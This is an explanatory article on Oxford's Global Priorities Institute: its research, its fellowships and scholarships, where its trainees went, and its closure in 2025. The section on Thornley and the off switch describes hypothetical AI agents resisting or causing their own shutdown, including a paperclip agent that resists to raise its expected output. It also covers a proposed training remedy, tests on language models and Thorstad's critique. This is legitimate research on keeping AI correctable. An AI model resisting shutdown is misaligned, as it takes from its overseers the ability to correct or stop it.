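# Oxford's Global Priorities Institute: how it trained researchers, and its closure in 2025

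## What the Global Priorities Institute was

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that opened in early 2018 under the philosopher Hilary Greaves and closed at the end of July 2025. Its researchers were philosophers at first, later joined by economists and psychologists. They worked on what they called global priorities research, the academic study of how to use limited resources to do the most good, judged impartially and without favouring one's own family or country. According to its closing page, the institute ran 20 academic workshops, a summer programme for early-career researchers and a predoctoral programme in economics. The page's publication list includes five books.

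Charities and finance ministries decide every year where money will do the most good, but GPI's researchers wanted to make comparisons that hardly anyone makes. Michelle Hutchinson, who handled the operations side of setting up the institute, gave an example in a podcast interview published as *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world* (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, 2017). Suppose one donor saves a child from malaria today and another averts a pandemic hundreds of years from now. Counting the lives on each side doesn't settle which donor did more good, because saving the child also has effects that continue for centuries. The parents might have had another child if this one had died, or the survivor might have descendants who would otherwise never exist.

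Questions like this lead quickly to longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do. The institute had chosen it as an initial focus by the end of 2018. In its review of 2020–21, the institute described longtermism as the view that the most cost-effective opportunities to do good lie in influencing the world thousands or even millions of years from now. Many philosophers reject this. Some doubt that we owe anything to people who may never exist, and others doubt that anyone can predict effects so far ahead. A good deal of the institute's work addressed these two disputes.

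### Why inside a university

The institute grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways to help others. Several of the movement's founders were academics, but they mostly did this work outside their academic jobs. One argument for keeping it separate was that donors were already giving money and needed answers quickly, while a journal article can take years.

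Hutchinson thought that staying outside academia was also risky, and she argued from history. Cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology attracted a lot of press in the 1970s, but their supporters dismissed academics in related fields, and chemists and cryobiologists tended to shut them out. By contrast, neoliberal economics was unfashionable in the 1940s, built a base in universities and dominated the discipline by the 1970s. A few hand-picked cases can't prove much, and Hutchinson acknowledged that cryonics may have stalled for other reasons. Her argument about hiring was stronger. Philosophers and economists who leave academia find it very hard to return to a top professorship, and GPI had already met talented researchers who would work on these questions only in a university post.

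Greaves gave another reason in Wiblin and Harris's *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (2018). She said students were coming across effective altruism on websites and in the pub but almost never in lectures, because lecturers base their syllabuses on academic literature and almost none existed on these questions. If GPI wrote that literature, she argued, the ideas would reach future leaders. They would also reach governments more directly, since governments consult academics, especially economists. GPI later described much the same distinction to applicants for its summer fellowship, between papers that reach decision-makers directly and papers that work through other academics.

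Greaves said openly that she expected a more rigorous treatment to win people over. She also said that this kind of paper, which writes up ideas the movement already holds, was only half of the plan, and that the other half would tackle questions on which the researchers were radically unsure. There is some tension between the two, because people who set out to write up what they already believe have less reason to look for flaws in it. Peer review was meant to push them to look, and GPI's main early measure of success was the number of its articles in top journals.

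Even the name of the institute, which lasted seven and a half years, was chosen partly with academics in mind. People had at first talked of an "Institute for Effective Altruism", but the founders wanted a name that had fewer connotations and covered what governments do, not just individual donors. Hutchinson said the name had to last a hundred years.

### The people and their contracts

An Oxford institute must have a host faculty, the department that employs its staff and must approve its hiring and fundraising. GPI's was the Faculty of Philosophy. That made it awkward to hire economists, who wanted to be based in the economics department. In October 2018 GPI had about four full-time philosophers and a smaller, part-time group in economics.

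The institute centred on Greaves, a professor, and two associate professors, William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen. The University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens* described their posts as core academic posts, which a donor's pledge of over £1 million had helped to secure. Core posts were not necessarily permanent. Hutchinson explained that the university would not hire anyone until it had the money for the whole contract, and that an open-ended contract needed an endowment large enough to pay the salary out of interest, which she put at around £5 million a person.

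The institute grew by hiring postdocs, who have a PhD and work on fixed-term contracts. The research jobs it was advertising at the end of 2017 ran for four years. Hutchinson said that researchers did no teaching and spent half their time on an agenda the group drew up together and the other half on anything they liked. The free half gave postdocs time to produce publications that hiring committees would recognise before their contracts ran out, because work on global priorities could be hard to place in the best journals.

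By late 2021 GPI had 15 full-time researchers. Its first two full-time postdocs in economics, Loren Fryxell and Benjamin Tereick, had arrived only in autumn 2020, nearly three years after the opening. Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad joined the philosophers at the same time.

Greaves described a way of working unusual in philosophy, where people tend to write alone and guard their ideas. About four researchers would go through a topic together, list the papers that somebody ought to write, and decide who was best placed to write each one. Colleagues put a lot of work into papers they did not co-author.

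GPI's most junior research employees were predoctoral fellows, economists who spend a year or more in a research job before beginning a PhD. Doctoral students were not staff, but GPI supported a few through scholarships, including one in philosophy and one in economics in 2020–21. Affiliates were established academics with jobs elsewhere, such as the Stanford economist Chad Jones. Much of the economics under GPI's name was the work of people it did not employ. This matters when judging the institute by its publication list, which marks staff and affiliates with different symbols and includes affiliates only in the economics section.

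### How the subject changed

The EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* lists longtermism and general issues in cause prioritisation as the two main research areas in the early years. Cause prioritisation means choosing between, say, global health and pandemic prevention. Around 2021 the staff ran a year-long pilot on a new area, political institutions, which included how a democracy might represent future generations. They also planned a project on long-range forecasting.

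Greaves stepped down as director in 2022. Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, took over in 2023 and set out her intentions in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. Vivalt had spent years compiling evidence on development programmes such as bed nets and cash transfers, hoping to find the best one for a given outcome, but found that results varied a great deal from place to place. She reasoned that if effects are that hard to predict in a well-studied field, they must be even harder to predict elsewhere. She wanted more work on decisions under uncertainty, and more empirical economics, since GPI's economists had mostly done theory. She also planned to expand into psychology and to look for useful things the existing teams could say about AI.

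In November 2024, eight months before it closed, the Global Priorities Institute (2024) replaced its single joint agenda with three. The philosophy agenda still opened with the long-term future and added sections on minds and wellbeing (including animals and possible digital minds), advanced AI, and broad questions of prioritisation. The *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) began with strategy in altruistic decisions, forecasting, and evidence on cost-effectiveness. The *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* (2024) began with what people value and how to foster values that would improve the world.

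The institute's output also shows the turn to AI. All thirteen philosophy items that the closing page lists under risks from AI date from 2023 or later. Elliott Thornley and David Thorstad, who disagree with each other, wrote or co-wrote six of them.

### Thornley and the off switch

Thornley works on the shutdown problem, which *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) defines as the task of designing an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent with goals can usually achieve more if it stays on, which gives it a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If it expects to do better switched off, it has a reason to press the button itself. Thornley proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere in one of these ways, even when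 they have to give something up to do so.

Thornley's proposed solution, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to train agents to have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. Among futures in which the agent runs until Tuesday, it prefers those where it gets more done, and likewise among futures in which it runs until Friday. But it has no preference between a Tuesday future and a Friday future. Thornley compares this to a free ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't slip the server a dollar to rig the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between a short run and a long one won't give anything up to make the long one more likely.

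Thornley works through the example of an agent that has turned out badly and cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of stopping after one step with 1 paperclip and a 10% chance of getting a second step and finishing with 3. If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip in each case, finishing with 0 or 2, but its chance of a second step rises to 90%. An agent that maximises its average number of paperclips will resist, because it can expect 1.8 rather than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares only futures of the same length. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip rather than 0 after one step, and 3 rather than 2 after two, so it lets the humans switch it off. The idea is attractive because the humans are safe here even though they failed to give the agent decent goals. The proof does require that the agent loses something by resisting.

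The work continued after the institute closed. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, tested a method for training such agents. The version on the forum LessWrong describes giving four language models choices in which they could give something up to influence when they were shut down. Compared with conventional fine-tuning, the method cut the share of answers that did so by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points where the models had little to gain from interfering. This is a real effect, but it is far from proof that the method would work on powerful agents acting in the world.

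### A critic on the staff

Thorstad spent much of his time at GPI arguing that longtermists claim too much, although Hutchinson had said that the institute wanted researchers who were "relatively value-aligned from the start".

Thorstad's paper "The scope of longtermism", which GPI published in its working paper series in 2021, notes that longtermism began as a view about philanthropists who are free to give to any cause, and that others later extended it to most human decisions. Thorstad argued that options whose far-future value outweighs everything else are rare, so the view often fails when a decision-maker has to stay within one cause area, and may also fail once we account for options that people don't know they have. Later articles in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* and *Ethics* challenged the astronomical value that longtermists place on reducing the risk of human extinction.

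"Against the Singularity Hypothesis" disputes the idea that AI systems able to improve themselves will set off runaway growth in machine intelligence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites it as one ground for doubting that anyone will be able to build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070. Events could undermine this argument more easily than any of his others.

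His colleagues did not treat him as an outsider. He wrote a paper with Mogensen, and he edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Greaves and Barrett, a volume that includes Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism. Mogensen also argued with a colleague in print, publishing a reply to MacAskill on whether we live at an unusually influential time.

Thorstad (June 2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it for anything. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down also gives the agent evidence that carrying on may be dangerous. Thorstad says the theorem leads to catastrophe only if one also assumes that the agent barely cares what humans want, even when they say so emphatically, and that this assumption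 needs an argument.

Thorstad also thinks Thornley's solution has a serious drawback. In one of his examples, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two moves, and pressing a button adds three more moves. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects both coins. Thornley's kind of agent is as likely to play the short game as the long one, however many coins the long game holds. Thorstad compares this agent to a man who reasons that he'll be better off not having paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail.

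Thornley answers that sort of comparison in a 2025 paper. The tax dodger goes wrong because he would much rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail, whereas the agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one. The agent is therefore not reasoning badly, but it still loses the coins. Whether they are worth giving up depends on how likely a capable agent is to resist when it matters, and the two former colleagues still disagree about that.

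## How its fellowship and early-career programmes worked

GPI's programmes for people starting out in research ranged from a four-day workshop, which Thorstad also helped to run, to four-year jobs. GPI needed people to hire, and it wanted academics elsewhere to take up its questions. In its report on 2018–19, it described its summer programme as serving both purposes.

The four-day event was the Open Student Workshop, which Thorstad organised with Bridget Williams for students from groups underrepresented in the field, such as women, people of colour and those who were the first in their family to go to university. Global Priorities Institute's *Open Student Workshop on Global Priorities Research (OSW-GPR)* gives the dates as 18 to 21 June 2023. Most places were meant for graduate students in economics or philosophy, though exceptional undergraduates near the end of their degrees could apply.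 Participants sat in on GPI's regular two-day research workshop and had individual coaching on their research and careers. GPI offered no stipend, but its partner Effective Ventures paid for accommodation and travel, including from abroad.

In its review of 2020–21, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) acknowledged "a heavy preponderance of white males" and worried that this was putting off talented people. When it announced the workshop, GPI added that a field that deals with moral and political questions will have blind spots if its members are too alike. The first workshop, in June 2022, drew 23 students. It lasted four days, which was enough time to meet people but not to write a paper, and GPI didn't ask for one.

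### The summer programme, step by step

GPI ran its first summer programme in 2018, as a scheme for research visitors. In its *Call for Applications* for 2019, it offered PhD students and other early-career researchers a stay of about eight weeks. Visitors would work largely on their own, on a project that could come out of their thesis. Fourteen came that year. By June 2021, GPI had renamed the scheme the Early Career Conference Programme, cut the stay to four weeks and increased the number of participants to 26.

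The programme took its final form in 2023 as the Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) asked applicants for a CV, a short statement of why they wanted to come, a reference, and a research agenda of up to one page setting out two or three ideas, which it told them it expected to be very rough. Master's and PhD students in philosophy or economics could apply, as could recent PhD graduates, and GPI was willing to take a few psychologists.

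Each fellow had a supervisor and spent the four weeks developing a proposal for a new research project, which could come from GPI's agenda or elsewhere. At a closing workshop, the fellows presented their proposals to one another and got feedback. Further work was optional, but GPI encouraged them to continue the project and meet their supervisor again during the following year. It planned to invite the whole cohort back the next June for a reunion alongside its research workshop, where anyone who had finished could present the result. It also planned to award a prize for the best paper.

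The Global Priorities Institute's *12th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, the programme for June 2023, lists talks by at least three people who had held fellowships in 2022. One of them, Ina Jäntgen, argued that the methods scientists commonly use to study long-run effects are poorly suited to showing that an effect persists, which is a problem for anyone hoping to base longtermist decisions on evidence.

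GPI asked fellows to produce less during their visits as the visits got shorter. In 2019 it gave the prize for the best write-up of a project at the end of the visit. By 2023 it wanted only a plan by then, and gave fellows a year to turn it into a paper. This seems sensible, since few people can write a good philosophy paper in four weeks on a topic that is new to them. But it also meant that fellows did most of the work after they went home, when they also had dissertations to write.

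### The merger with the Forethought Foundation

Fellows who were still students also received £5,000 from the Forethought Foundation, a partner organisation that supported academic research on longtermism and worked in the same building. The foundation's *Global Priorities Fellowship*, which it advertised in November 2018, was originally a separate scheme. It paid £5,000 a year to graduate students wherever they lived, and they could extend it until they finished their degree. Its fellows could also apply for full PhD funding that was not open to anyone else.

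The two schemes came together in stages. For summer 2022, the Global Priorities Institute and Forethought used a joint application, and everyone who came to Oxford for the four weeks automatically received Forethought's fellowship unless they opted out. Students could also hold the fellowship without visiting. Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* lists 37 people in the 2022 cohort, but the number who were in Oxford that June may have been different.

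In 2023 the partners merged the schemes completely. The Global Priorities Institute's *Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship* lists the first merged programme for 12 June to 7 July. The merger opened the summer visit to master's students, where previously it had been only for PhD students and above. But it excluded students who couldn't spend June in Oxford, because the stipend now came with the visit. In 2022 fellows could renew the stipend for a second year, but it seems to have become a single payment in 2023, since that year's announcement doesn't mention renewal.

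### Scholarships and research jobs

GPI also paid for a few people to take a doctorate (DPhil) at Oxford. The Parfit Scholarship covered philosophy students' fees and gave them at least £19,000 a year for three years (Global Priorities Institute, *The Parfit Scholarship*). Many of them would already have funding from elsewhere, in which case GPI's money started when that ran out, so that the student had four years of funding in total. The Atkinson Scholarship was a similar award for economics students. GPI paid for the first two years and the Department of Economics paid for the rest.

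From 2019 to 2023, GPI awarded at most two scholarships a year across both subjects. Candidates had not yet started a doctorate, and GPI chose among them partly on how much it expected them to contribute to global priorities research over their careers. Students already at Oxford could compete for a smaller award. According to GPI's *The winner of the Derek Parfit Memorial Prize has been announced*, this was worth £5,000 a year for up to nine terms, and the winner would spend one term on a separate project at GPI.

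In January 2019, GPI announced a predoctoral programme in economics to give graduates the research training they would need to get into a top PhD programme. It did so because effective altruism had attracted many young people with a first degree in economics, but few senior economists worked directly on GPI's questions. GPI expected to take two graduates in the first year.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Pre-doctoral Research Fellow in Economics*, a job description for 2020, offered £29,176 to £34,804 a year for one or two years, at the fellow's choice. Fellows would spend about a third of their time as research assistants to an Oxford economist, another third on their own research, and the rest helping to plan GPI's work, for example by reviewing the literature on a possible paper topic. They could also attend the economics department's seminars and, with permission, take one of its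 graduate courses. This experience would matter to a doctoral admissions committee regardless of its views on longtermism.

Selection was demanding for a junior post. Longlisted applicants answered questions over video for 20 minutes about their interest in effective altruism and global priorities research. Those who got through wrote a research proposal of up to 1,000 words, did a short work task and had an interview. GPI became less strict about fellows' later careers. In 2019 it required them to intend an academic career in global priorities research, and discouraged people heading for mainstream development economics. In its 2020 job description, it asked only for an interest in the subject and in doctoral research in economics.

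The postdocs had the longest commitment. Global Priorities Institute's *Vacancies*, from a later economics hiring round, offered a choice of two or four years with a possible extension, and a mentor in the economics department. The two-year option suited people who had a job to go back to. Global Priorities Institute's *Senior Research Fellow in Economics* listed a salary of £41,526 to £49,553 for a more experienced researcher on a four-year contract. Candidates would have cared most about the four years, because economics papers can easily take that long to write and publish.

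### Why no fellowship ran in 2024

GPI ran no summer fellowship in 2024. When it announced its new research agendas that November, a commenter took the missing programme as one sign that money was short. Vivalt, who was about to leave as director, replied that funding was tighter than before but was not the main reason. The programme took "massive amounts of researcher time", all at one time of year, which made it hard to compensate for. Vivalt also said that GPI had got much more out of the top few participants than out of the average one, so it could run the programme less often, admit fewer people and keep most of the benefit.

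Lower costs were a side benefit, on this account. That is believable, since the stipends came from Forethought.

Vivalt didn't give a figure for the researcher time, but it can be roughly estimated. If each participant got three hours a week of a supervisor's time, including the reading of drafts, the 26 participants in June 2021 would have needed 312 hours over four weeks (26 × 3 × 4). Split evenly among GPI's 15 full-time researchers, that is about 21 hours each, or just over five hours a week, not counting time spent reading applications or organising events.

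Twenty-one hours a year is not much, so if the assumption is roughly right, most of the burden must have come from other work. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), another research group in Oxford's philosophy faculty, published estimates of the time spent on a six-week remote fellowship it ran for 27 people in 2020. Mentors spent about 170 hours, which is well under half the weekly rate assumed above. The two organisers spent about 280. One-to-one conversations with other researchers took perhaps 100 more, administration 110 to 130, and reading applications 40 to 60. Mentoring took less than a quarter of the total.

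GPI's programme was shorter and met in person, so these figures are only a rough guide to it. They still suggest that cutting supervision would have saved little and removed something participants valued. FHI's fellows rated mentoring and introductions to researchers above every other part of their programme.

The timing probably made the five hours a week of supervision harder to manage. In June 2023 the student workshop and the main research workshop both fell within the fellowship's four weeks, and the supervisors were also hosting those workshops.

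GPI planned to bring the fellowship back from 15 June to 10 July 2025. It probably did not take place, though no source confirms this either way. The fellowship page showed no open call in March 2025, which was late to begin choosing people for June. Applications for the 2023 programme had closed in mid-January. The top of the page said applications would open in autumn or winter 2024, but further down it said autumn or winter 2025, after the programme would have finished. GPI's closing notice praised the summer fellowship but didn't say when it last ran.

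### Was it the right design?

Vivalt's case for running the programme less often is that economists commonly spend six years on a PhD, so a student who misses one summer can come to another. This argument is weaker for master's students, whom GPI had only just begun to admit. A new project is also most likely to change PhD students' direction before they have settled on a dissertation, and a programme that runs every second or third year will miss some of them at that stage. A gap would also prevent returning fellows from meeting the next cohort at the reunion, as intended.

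FHI's figures suggest that a small programme every year would be a poor compromise. The fellowship that FHI's replaced had 11 participants in 2019 and took about 200 hours to organise. FHI's had 27 participants and took about 280 hours, although it had three times as many applications and its organisers had to redesign everything for remote work. Organising time evidently grows far more slowly than the number of participants, so halving the intake would halve the supervision but leave most of the organising to be done every summer. If researcher time was the real constraint, Vivalt was right to want fewer summers as well as fewer people.

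It is harder to say whether GPI should have been more selective. A few participants matter most, but selectors can use that fact only if they can identify those people beforehand. If five people out of 26 account for most of the benefit, a committee that admits only ten and can't tell who the five are will get about two of them on average. A CV and a page of rough ideas give selectors little evidence, particularly when the ideas are meant to be new to the applicant. FHI thought the smaller 2019 cohort had produced proportionally more clear successes, but noted that luck or meeting in person could explain this.

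GPI also selected people by admitting them broadly and then concentrating on those who did well. Queen's University's *Owen Clifton awarded visitorship at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute* describes Clifton, a doctoral student who spent June 2022 at GPI, as one of only a couple of former fellows invited back for the summer term of 2023. Working with someone for four weeks reveals far more than an application does. The drawback is that the first stage takes all the researcher time that Vivalt wanted to save, but it would be the better design for an institute with more staff or a quieter June.

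Whether students should start a new project or work on their existing thesis depends on what a programme is for. If GPI had mainly wanted finished papers, it should have let people bring thesis chapters, as it did in 2019. They would have arrived knowing the literature, and their universities would have been paying them to finish. But many of those chapters would have been written anyway. GPI wanted to draw people into the field, and a new project is more likely to be one the student would never have started without the visit. Students also abandon more of these projects, because their own departments have no particular reason to want them finished.

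Students considering a programme like this should first check whether the new project could count towards their degree. GPI similarly advised candidates for its Parfit Memorial Prize to get their supervisor's approval before applying, because the project might take up much of a term.

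## What became of the people it trained

When it closed in 2025, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) published a list of the universities its predoctoral fellows had gone on to. It published no such list for summer fellows or postdocs, so anyone tracing their careers has to rely on old staff pages and biographies. Evidence is scarcest for the summer fellows, who were the largest group.

### Predoctoral fellows

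The list has 14 placements: two at Chicago, two at the London School of Economics (LSE), and one each at Berkeley, Stanford, Northwestern, Georgetown, Columbia, MIT, MIT's Sloan School of Management, Oxford, Toulouse and Zurich. GPI didn't say what the fellows were doing there, but most were presumably taking PhDs, since that was the point of the programme. The Forethought Foundation's list of 2022 fellows includes one of them, Maxime Cugnon de Sévricourt, then in the second year of a PhD at Georgetown.

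GPI also didn't say how many fellows it had hired, so any success rate is a rough guess. Its *Our team* page listed three predoctoral fellows in June 2022 and four in 2025, including one in psychology. If GPI employed three or four at a time for six years and each stayed 18 months, it hired 12 to 16 people, and almost all of them must have been placed. If each stayed only a year, it hired 18 to 24, and the share placed could be as low as 58%.

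The destinations of GPI's fellows are much like those of an ordinary economics department. For comparison, LSE's *Predoctoral Research Assistant Placements* lists ten PhD places for 2025 and twelve for 2026, at universities that include Berkeley, Stanford, MIT, Columbia and Oxford. GPI's fellows had spent part of their time on questions that most admissions committees had never thought about, but this doesn't seem to have hurt them.

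Neither list shows who failed to get a place. Harvard Kennedy School's *Former predoctoral fellows* is a better model. It covers the Reimagining the Economy programme and gives each person's name, year of leaving and first placement. It shows that one fellow who left in 2023 and another who left in 2024 went to a second predoctoral job rather than a PhD. Anyone offered a job like this would benefit from asking the employer for the same information.

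Some of GPI's fellows also published research, and publishing before a PhD is harder than getting into a PhD programme. Gustav Alexandrie and the economist Maya Eden wrote a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* arguing that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. Luis Mota Freitas co-wrote a journal article on quadratic funding, a way of matching donations that favours projects with many small donors.

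### Summer fellows

GPI said in its closing notice that the summer fellowship had introduced many early-career researchers to the field, but gave no figures on what they did next. The closest thing to a record of them is the Forethought Foundation's list of 37 fellows for 2022, with a short biography of each, though some may not have come to Oxford.

These people were already doing well. Thirty-four of the 37 were taking a PhD or about to begin one, including four each at MIT, Oxford and Cambridge. Basil Halperin, for example, was studying long-run growth and monetary economics at MIT after working in tech and finance. If many of the 37 are professors in ten years, that will be very weak evidence that their four weeks in Oxford helped them.

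Their interests varied more than their universities did. Maximilian Maier was already writing a PhD on the psychology of existential risk, meaning threats such as human extinction. Owen Clifton, whom GPI later invited back, had a project on the ethics of policies that affect the far future. But Caleb Maresca was studying how to use AI to manage investment portfolios, and Urte Laukaityte worked on the philosophy of psychiatry. The fellowship would deserve much more credit if Laukaityte spent a career on existential risk than if Maier did, because Maier was already studying it.

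Five of the 37 have papers on GPI's final publication list: David Rhys Bernard, Karri Heikkinen, Harry Lloyd, Leora Sung and Maier. The fellowship does not explain all five, because at least two had written for GPI before they became fellows. Lloyd's paper, which defends giving less weight to the distant future, dates from 2021. A first version of Bernard's, on estimating a policy's long-term effects without long-term data, appeared in September 2020, according to the EA Forum's index of posts about GPI.

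The fellowship may still have helped. The 2023 version of Bernard's paper has two co-authors from GPI's staff, who may well have improved it. Heikkinen's paper came out in 2022, which is too close to the fellowship to tell whether the fellowship helped. Sung's article appeared in *Mind*, one of the leading philosophy journals, in 2024. Maier's article, on how children and adults value animals, came out the same year, with the GPI psychologist Lucius Caviola among its co-authors. Only these two of the five clearly came out after the fellowship, and Sung's could have begun as a thesis chapter.

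### Postdocs and doctoral scholars

To avoid picking out only the successes, this section starts from a complete list from June 2022, when the Global Priorities Institute had seven postdocs and five doctoral students on its scholarships. By 2025, according to the institute, four of the seven postdocs were still there, and one of them, Adam Bales, had become assistant director. Two had become assistant professors at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. The institute's page no longer listed the seventh, the economist Benjamin Tereick.

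The two at Vanderbilt are Thorstad and the political philosopher Jacob Barrett. According to MINT Lab's *David Thorstad*, Thorstad completed a PhD at Harvard in 2020, spent three years at GPI, and then moved to Vanderbilt. Philosophy postdocs hope for an assistant professorship, which is the usual first step towards a permanent post in the United States. The appointment suggests that arguing against the institute's main idea did not harm Thorstad's career.

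Other former staff have moved to universities too. Mattie Toma, who studies how policymakers respond to evidence, is an assistant professor at Warwick Business School. Christian Tarsney, who was assistant director for philosophy in 2022, went to the University of Texas at Austin as a researcher. Hutchinson had argued that people who leave academia find it hard to get back in. Thorstad, Barrett and Toma never left academia, which is a point in favour of having put GPI inside a university.

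Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan was GPI's assistant director for economics from 2018 and its acting director between Greaves and Vivalt. He then went to lead research on cause prioritisation at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that also funded GPI. The question was much the same as at GPI, but he was now working directly for an organisation that decides how to spend money.

Of the five doctoral scholars, one still held that position in 2025 and two were no longer listed on the page. The other two, Elliott Thornley and Philip Trammell, now work largely on AI.

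Thornley began at Oxford with papers on population ethics, which asks how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people. According to the University of Oxford's *Elliott Thornley*, the DPhil ended in 2022. Thornley then held a fellowship for philosophers at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, in 2023, followed by a postdoc at GPI. The Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley* now describes Thornley as a postdoctoral associate at MIT, still working on the shutdown problem. Thornley has had a productive career but does not yet have a permanent post. Because the Center for AI Safety fellowship came between two periods at Oxford, it is hard to say which institution led Thornley to work on AI.

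Trammell was an economics scholar and research affiliate at GPI. Stanford HAI's *Philip Trammell*, written as the DPhil was ending, announced a postdoc at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. Trammell is now a research scholar there and a senior researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI (Epoch AI's *Phil Trammell*). In a July 2026 report for Epoch, Trammell asked whether limits on how far research can be divided up and the results recombined might stall AI progress, even with millions of virtual researchers. The topic follows closely from earlier work at Oxford, where in early 2021 GPI published a paper by Trammell and Anton Korinek on economic growth under transformative AI.

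At Stanford, Trammell works with Chad Jones, a GPI affiliate who gave one of its annual lectures in 2021. Tarsney's new university also employs two GPI affiliates, the economists Dean Spears and Kevin Kuruc. GPI may have helped its junior researchers by introducing them to established academics, a benefit that doesn't appear in a list of publications. But people who work on the same narrow set of questions tend to end up in the same few places anyway.

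### Would they have got there anyway?

A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose GPI hired 16 predoctoral fellows and 14 got good PhD places, but 11 of them would have got such places after some other research job. GPI's effect would be three extra places, not 14. The 11 is invented but plausible, because GPI advertised the job to people who already wanted academic careers in economics and selected them for many of the qualities that admissions committees look for.

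Even three would overstate the benefit to the world. Good PhD programmes admit about the same number of students each year whatever GPI does, so if one of its fellows gets a place at MIT, somebody else probably doesn't. Replacing one economist with another can still do a lot of good if the fellow goes on to study pandemics or AI and the other person would have studied something less important. The benefit therefore depends on what the fellows work on after they are admitted, which a list of universities doesn't show.

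The same goes for postdocs. Thorstad had a Harvard PhD and would very likely have found another research job in 2020, but another employer is much less likely to have paid a young philosopher to spend three years critiquing the arguments for longtermism. GPI's main effect on Thorstad and Barrett was probably on what they studied.

A survey that starts with well-known names can also mislead. Thornley, Trammell and Thorstad are easy to follow because they write publicly about AI or longtermism. Toby Newberry, a GPI scholar in the same year, wrote two technical reports for the institute, one on how many lives the future might hold and one on the cost-effectiveness of looking for asteroids. Newberry, Tereick and Emily Oehlsen are the three people on the 2022 list who were no longer on the staff page by 2025. They may have done as well as the others or better, but such a survey would miss them.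 It would also miss people who left for unrelated work, because they have little reason to mention GPI in a public biography.

Testimonials have the same problem, but worse. Global Priorities Institute's *Current job openings* quotes past visitors, including the philosopher Stefan Riedener, who said he had been more productive at GPI than he had been for a very long time. He was at least comparing his visit with his normal working life, and GPI later published his paper on human extinction and Christian ethics. But GPI chose the quotations, and it was unlikely to include visitors who had found their summer there unproductive.

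### What GPI measured

In January 2022, the Global Priorities Institute wrote that it had a reasonably clear idea of what it wanted to achieve within fifty years, and of nearer goals such as publishing in prestigious journals and encouraging others to work on its topics. But it had no agreed quantitative indicators of progress towards those goals. It used what it called "crude indicators", such as the number of papers, which did not reflect a paper's quality, importance or influence on philanthropists.

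The institute began designing better measures in 2021 but paused the project when its research manager resigned, planning to resume once it had hired a replacement. If the project did resume, its results don't appear in the closing notice three and a half years later, which gives the number of workshops and the predoctoral placements but no success rates.

The same 2022 report gave only attendance figures for GPI's three online workshops, which drew 61 economists and 118 philosophers from outside the institute. For senior visitors, it gave more useful information about what they did afterwards. Of the eight GPI hosted, five were later collaborating with its researchers or pursuing their own projects that fitted its agenda very closely. The report gave no equivalent figure for the 26 early-career participants that summer, although GPI could have obtained one by sending each of them a short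 email a year later.

Outsiders didn't fill the gap. Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, tried to quantify the impact of such groups but didn't arrive at numbers that would let him rank them. He was unsure of the value of GPI's work and of his own ability to judge it. He thought the institute was mostly trying to build an academic consensus that could later support policy, and its economics seemed more valuable to him than its philosophy. He also thought longtermism was gaining ground in universities, for instance through courses, but couldn't tell how much GPI had contributed.

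That last question is the one that matters for training, but Sempere didn't look at any trainees' careers. He also warned readers not to rely on the review for real decisions, noting that he had made significant errors on at least three of ten items in an earlier set of evaluations. His review is weak evidence for or against GPI. Its more useful lesson comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that tracked how many people had changed their career plans because of the charity. That is much closer to a counterfactual measure than a count of papers is. But the charity believed plan changes captured only a minority of its value, and Sempere worried that it was measuring what was easy to see.

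### A fairer test

The obvious improvement would be to compare people GPI accepted with people it narrowly rejected. The committee ranks its applicants, and those just above the cutoff are probably very similar to those just below it. Someone could then look up both groups five years later and count how many are working on global priorities research. They would have to search equally hard for both groups, since accepted applicants stay on the mailing list and are easier to find.

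Such a comparison would have involved too few people to be reliable. Suppose GPI had kept records on five people on either side of the acceptance line for five summers, giving 25 in each group, and found that 40% of those accepted were in the field compared with 20% of those rejected. That would be a large effect for a four-week programme, but the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points either way, so the true effect could be zero. GPI would have needed about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size. It could not have reached that number alone in the time it had, but several similar programmes could have pooled their records.

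Another difficulty is that a comparison at the cut-off measures the effect on the weakest people admitted, whereas Vivalt said that the top few participants account for most of the benefit. If the programme mainly helps outstanding people, the comparison could find no effect even though the programme was worth running. Choosing at random among all the good applicants would solve this, but it would mean turning away some of the best. Few directors would accept that, although GPI's publication list does include an experiment in which researchers assigned training in altruism at random.

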